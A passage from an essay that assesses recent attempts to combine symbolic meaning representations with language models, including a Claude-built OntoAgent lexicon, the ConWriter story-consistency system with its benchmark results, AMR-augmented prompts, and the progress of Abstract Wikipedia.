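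The point about annotation was fair in 2017, but it does not apply to the first stage of training a language model. GPT-2 learned from web text that nobody had annotated for it. People wrote that text for their own reasons, and OpenAI did not have to pay them to write it. Current models also learn from human judgements of their replies, but by then they already have a very broad vocabulary. Church was right that the field would have to go beyond short word sequences, but it did so with larger statistical models.

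The argument about funding is harder to settle, because we can't know what would have happened if the money had been spent differently. Still, statistical systems reached broad coverage first, which gave funders a good reason to prefer them. McShane wrote that knowledge engineering "is just work" once researchers have settled on their methods. That may be true, but the objection was that it took too much work.

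In 2026, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues gave the cost more weight, writing that knowledge-based AI "has a cost problem". They reported that earlier attempts to fill knowledge bases using dictionaries, annotated texts and machine learning had only moderate success, and they now propose using language models to fill them.

### Nine entries from a text about a fuse

Their experiment used one text of about 75 words on replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent's analyser found no entry for six of the words: "amperage", "bin", "fuse", "holder", "rating" and "retrieve". It also lacked the right senses of "store" and "pull". The laboratory's robots had already worked on simulated ship maintenance, so these gaps in a familiar subject show how much a broad lexicon still has to cover.

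Nirenburg and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 the ontology, the lexicon, 1,780 checked meaning representations and the analyser's partial understanding of the text. They also gave it written descriptions of how to choose a meaning for a new word. They trace the entry for "holder" like this:

1. The text says to insert the fuse into the holder. The ontology requires the destination of INSERT to be a physical object or a place, so "holder" must mean something of that kind.
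2. The ontology has no concept called HOLDER.
3. Some similar words already have entries. "Receptacle" leads to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET and "bracket" to FASTENER.
4. No existing lexicon entry mentions "holder".
5. A search for words that people use in similar contexts adds "clip", which also leads to FASTENER.
6. CONTAINER passes the test for a suitable meaning, because a container can be the destination of INSERT and can have physical objects as parts.
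7. Claude adds the condition that this kind of container is an instrument of holding, which does not conflict with anything CONTAINER inherits.

The new entry therefore defines a holder as a container for holding things. Like the entry for "moor", it adds a condition to an existing concept. The method does this whenever that concept is good enough for the inferences the system needs.

"Power panel" was harder. The analyser first interpreted it as a construction board with some unspecified relation to energy, but that concept covered only parts of buildings, and this panel was on a ship. Claude rejected BOX and CONTAINER because they had no electrical state, and ELECTRICAL-EQUIPMENT because it had no door. DEVICE was too general, so Claude created POWER-PANEL, a kind of DEVICE that has a door and circuit breakers and distributes electricity.

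In total, Claude proposed nine lexicon entries and two new concepts. Seven of the entries used concepts that OntoAgent already had, so most of what OntoAgent lacked was vocabulary. This is encouraging for the critics, because linking a word to an existing concept takes less work than defining a new one.

### What passing the checks means

All the new entries and concepts passed OntoAgent's automatic checks, which test whether a concept exists, whether it can have the proposed properties and whether its new conditions conflict with inherited ones. For example, the checks would reject an entry that defined a holder as an event. They flag contradictions for a person to review, since a contradiction may be a real exception, such as a bird that cannot fly.

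But an entry can meet the requirements and still be wrong. ELECTRICAL-SOCKET also seems to meet the requirement for a destination, and it is arguably closer to a fuse holder than CONTAINER is. The published steps do not show why CONTAINER was chosen.

The entry for "fuse" is a more serious example. Claude linked it to CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with extra conditions. Both devices cut off a dangerous current, but a person can reset a circuit breaker and has to replace a blown fuse, which is what the text was about. The extra conditions may record this difference, but POWER-PANEL lists only CIRCUIT-BREAKER and DOOR as its parts. A robot that relied on this list might try to reset a fuse.

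The experiment also did not test the division of labour that Nirenburg and colleagues recommend. Claude handled every step, including those they consider inherently symbolic, such as comparing a property with its inherited limits. A conventional program would apply such a rule the same way every time, but a language model might not. The trace for "holder" was also reconstructed afterwards.

Nirenburg and colleagues present the experiment only as a test of viability. They have not measured accuracy at scale, compared the cost with that of writing entries by hand, or tried abstract words or metaphors. Their method also needs a well-developed ontology. They hope people will eventually check entries instead of writing them, which could save a great deal of time. But checking could become the new bottleneck, because a reviewer would need to know both the ontology and the subject matter, such as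 the difference between a fuse and a circuit breaker.

Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, describe a design that separates these jobs more clearly. A language model reads chemistry papers and adds facts to a database, but only through software tools generated from an ontology. If a fact breaks a rule, the tool rejects it and returns the reason, and the model tries again. In tests on 30 papers, they found that this feedback made the system's records of laboratory procedures more complete. They also compared its output with records people had made from the same papers, which tests whether the facts are correct as well as whether they fit the ontology.

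Some other laboratories test a robot's knowledge by seeing whether it completes a task, such as making coffee. Nirenburg and colleagues object that a robot may succeed by luck despite a false belief. That is a good reason not to rely on success alone, but a robot's failure to reset a fuse would reveal an error that OntoAgent's checks missed.

The experiment also raises a problem for premise 3, the claim that language models lack understanding. Claude gave nine expressions plausible meanings, written in a notation that the critics designed to represent meaning. If understanding is an ability, this is some evidence that Claude has it. Nirenburg and colleagues say that the model contributes knowledge of how people use words, while the ontology supplies the interpretation. But Claude had to use the ontology sensibly to produce the entries.

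### A language model that writes under checks

Nirenburg and colleagues want a symbolic system at the centre, supported by a language model. They criticise the more common arrangement, in which the language model is central and explicit knowledge only filters its output.

In their design, OntoAgent determines the content, and the language model helps to fill the lexicon or choose between finished sentences. This limits the harm the model can do, but the agent can generate text only about subjects its knowledge base covers. A language model that writes under symbolic checks can cover almost any subject immediately, but the checks protect only against errors their developers anticipated.

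*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the second design to long stories. The program has a language model write one scene at a time and keeps two records. A fixed record contains the premise, the rules of the story's world and the characters' attributes. A changing record contains the events so far, the timeline, the state of each person and object, and any unresolved plot points.

Before each scene, ConWriter lists what must be true at the start, what must be true at the end and what must not happen. If Elena is going to sell her car, for example, she must own it at the start and not at the end, and her eyes must not change colour. The model drafts the scene, and the program counts the conditions the draft violates, along with any errors in the timeline, characters, basic facts, common sense or style. If the count is zero, the program accepts the scene and updates the changing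 record. Otherwise, the model rewrites the faulty sentences, up to a set number of times.

ConWriter also estimates which sentences are risky, using the model's token probabilities if they are available. Otherwise, it uses the variety of words and the amount of punctuation, which seem unlikely to reveal much about who owns the car. It combines these estimates into a score for the scene:

risk = α × (average over all sentences) + β × (highest sentence) + γ × (sudden jumps)

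The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. A high score leads to more checking, but does not trigger a rewrite by itself.

This design avoids one weakness of a general ontology because its rules come from the story. A cartoon character can light a campfire on the sea bed if the fixed record allows it. But the program cannot look up whether a scene meets its conditions, because checking them requires language understanding. If the scene says that Elena counted the money and handed over the keys, the system has to infer that she has sold the car. ConWriter presumably relies on the language model for this.

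Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on ConStory-Bench, the set of story prompts that uses o4-mini to find contradictions. They compared it with DOME, an earlier system that gives a model outlines and a memory. The table shows the average number of contradictions per 10,000 words for three models (Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano):

| Minimum story length | Model alone | DOME | ConWriter |
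|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter had the lowest average at every length, while DOME sometimes did worse than the model alone. So a plan and a memory may not be enough unless something checks the text against them.

The samples had only 20 stories for each combination of model, method and length. In a separate test at 3,000 words, ConWriter cut GPT-5's error rate from 0.31 to 0.07, but those rates came from two detected errors in the 20 stories GPT-5 wrote alone and one in the 20 it wrote with ConWriter. The ConWriter stories were also over 50% longer on average, which lowers the rate for the same number of errors. A difference of one error could easily be chance, especially since o4-mini misses many contradictions and sometimes reports false ones.

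DeepSeek's result at 3,000 words is more convincing. Its error rate fell from 1.07 to 0.13, or from roughly ten detected errors to one. GPT-5.4-nano had no detected errors at that length, so ConWriter could not lower its rate.

ConWriter did not work reliably with GPT-5 on longer stories. When the program reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to correct them, or made the story too short while correcting them. Li and colleagues therefore report no ConWriter results for GPT-5 at 6,000 or 12,000 words.

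They also removed parts of the program one at a time to test what each contributed. DeepSeek's rate at 3,000 words rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing record, to 0.68 without the scene checks and to 0.55 without the risk estimates. These versions wrote roughly twice as much text, which may account for some of the increase, but the results suggest that both the record and the checks helped.

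The extra control requires many more tokens. DeepSeek used about 63,000 tokens to continue a story alone and 496,000 with ConWriter. GPT-5.4-nano used thirteen times as many with ConWriter as without it. Li and colleagues measured contradictions and length, but not whether the stories were worth reading. A story with few details has less to contradict, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean a better story.

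These results give some support to the critics' view that an explicit record of meaning helps a generator avoid errors. But ConWriter's record describes only the story it is writing, and the program does not need a hand-built ontology of the world.

### Giving a model the meaning of a sentence

ConWriter gathers facts that would otherwise be scattered through thousands of words. Researchers have also tried giving language models a formal representation of a single sentence, usually in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that shows a sentence as a graph of concepts and their roles. The graph for "The boy wants to go" links the boy to both an act of wanting and an act of going. This makes explicit that the boy himself is the one who would go, which English speakers infer from the grammar.

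In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Jin and colleagues (2024) added AMR graphs to prompts for five tasks, including translation and recognising paraphrases. The graphs generally hurt performance more than they helped. Errors tended to involve names and multiword expressions, or to occur when the model had to go from the graph to its final answer.

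*SR-LLM* (2025) suggests that the notation was part of the problem, because it looks like code that models rarely see in training. When the researchers described the graphs in ordinary language, performance improved on a range of tests. On one paraphrase test, it improved by 3.17% with a prompt alone and 12.38% with further training.

These tests cast doubt on premise 4, that language models make errors because they lack explicit meaning representations. If that were the main cause, supplying such a representation should help substantially, whatever the notation. However, an AMR graph adds no facts to the sentence it comes from, and the program that produces it can make mistakes. The nested basketball records helped more, probably because they made the facts of a long game easier to find.

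The critics could also object that AMR is too shallow. Many of its verb senses come from PropBank, which Nirenburg and colleagues contrast with OntoAgent's resources because it lists patterns of verbs and their participants without a model of the world. An AMR graph therefore doesn't include the knowledge that a holder is a physical object. Claude received OntoAgent's richer representations in the fuse experiment, but Nirenburg and colleagues didn't report a comparison without them.

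### Abstract Wikipedia

Another way to reduce the work of knowledge-based generation is to share it among volunteers and reuse the results in many languages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, approved Abstract Wikipedia in 2020 for this purpose. Contributors specify the content of an article once, in a language-independent form, and programs called functions turn it into text.

Denny Vrandečić, who proposed the project, had sketched the idea in 2013. One line with codes for Berlin, for Germany and for the relation between them would produce "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in English and "Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands" in German. Volunteers write the functions on a separate site, Wikifunctions, which opened in 2023. The facts can come from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database.

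To publish 1,000 articles in 100 languages by hand, people would write 100,000 texts. With Abstract Wikipedia, they would write 1,000 content specifications and a set of functions for each language. Each new article could then appear in every language that had the necessary functions.

The public preview of Abstract Wikipedia began in March 2026. The site reached 500 content pages on April 6 and 1,000 on April 10 (Wikimedia, 2026). According to its own description, it is an early beta, and other Wikipedias will be able to use its content in future. By May, the team had identified five Wikipedias as possible pilots.

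Progress beyond English has been slow. In July, a contributor reported in Wikifunctions' *Project chat* (2026) that articles were almost never fully available in French or German. Volunteers had translated thousands of function names and descriptions, which makes the site easier to use but does not produce articles. Igbo, a Nigerian language, was among the most active for such translations, yet one person had written all the Igbo functions. Writing a function for a language requires someone who knows its grammar and can program, and such people are hard to find.

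The quality of the text is also in dispute. Critics complained that articles repeated the same words in every sentence. A supporter replied that contributors saw this as a low priority and could fix it by using pronouns or combining a person's occupations in a list.

Contributors to Wikifunctions disagree about how to judge the project. In July, one invited others to a formal discussion of its future and pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation had expected the first articles in 2023. A supporter thought it was too early to decide, only four months after the preview began. Four Google fellows working on the project had already said, in an evaluation reported in January 2023, that its technical plan put it at "substantial risk of failure". They recommended a unified approach to language generation, using existing software where possible. The foundation's staff replied that existing tools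 such as Grammatical Framework could not support some African languages.

Hand-written functions could be most useful for languages with too little text to train a good language model, but those languages may also have the fewest people who can write the functions. At Wikimedia's annual conference in July 2026, a speaker of Tyap, a language of Nigeria, was able to use Abstract Wikipedia in Tyap only because he also spoke English. Volunteers had translated almost none of the functions' names into Tyap.
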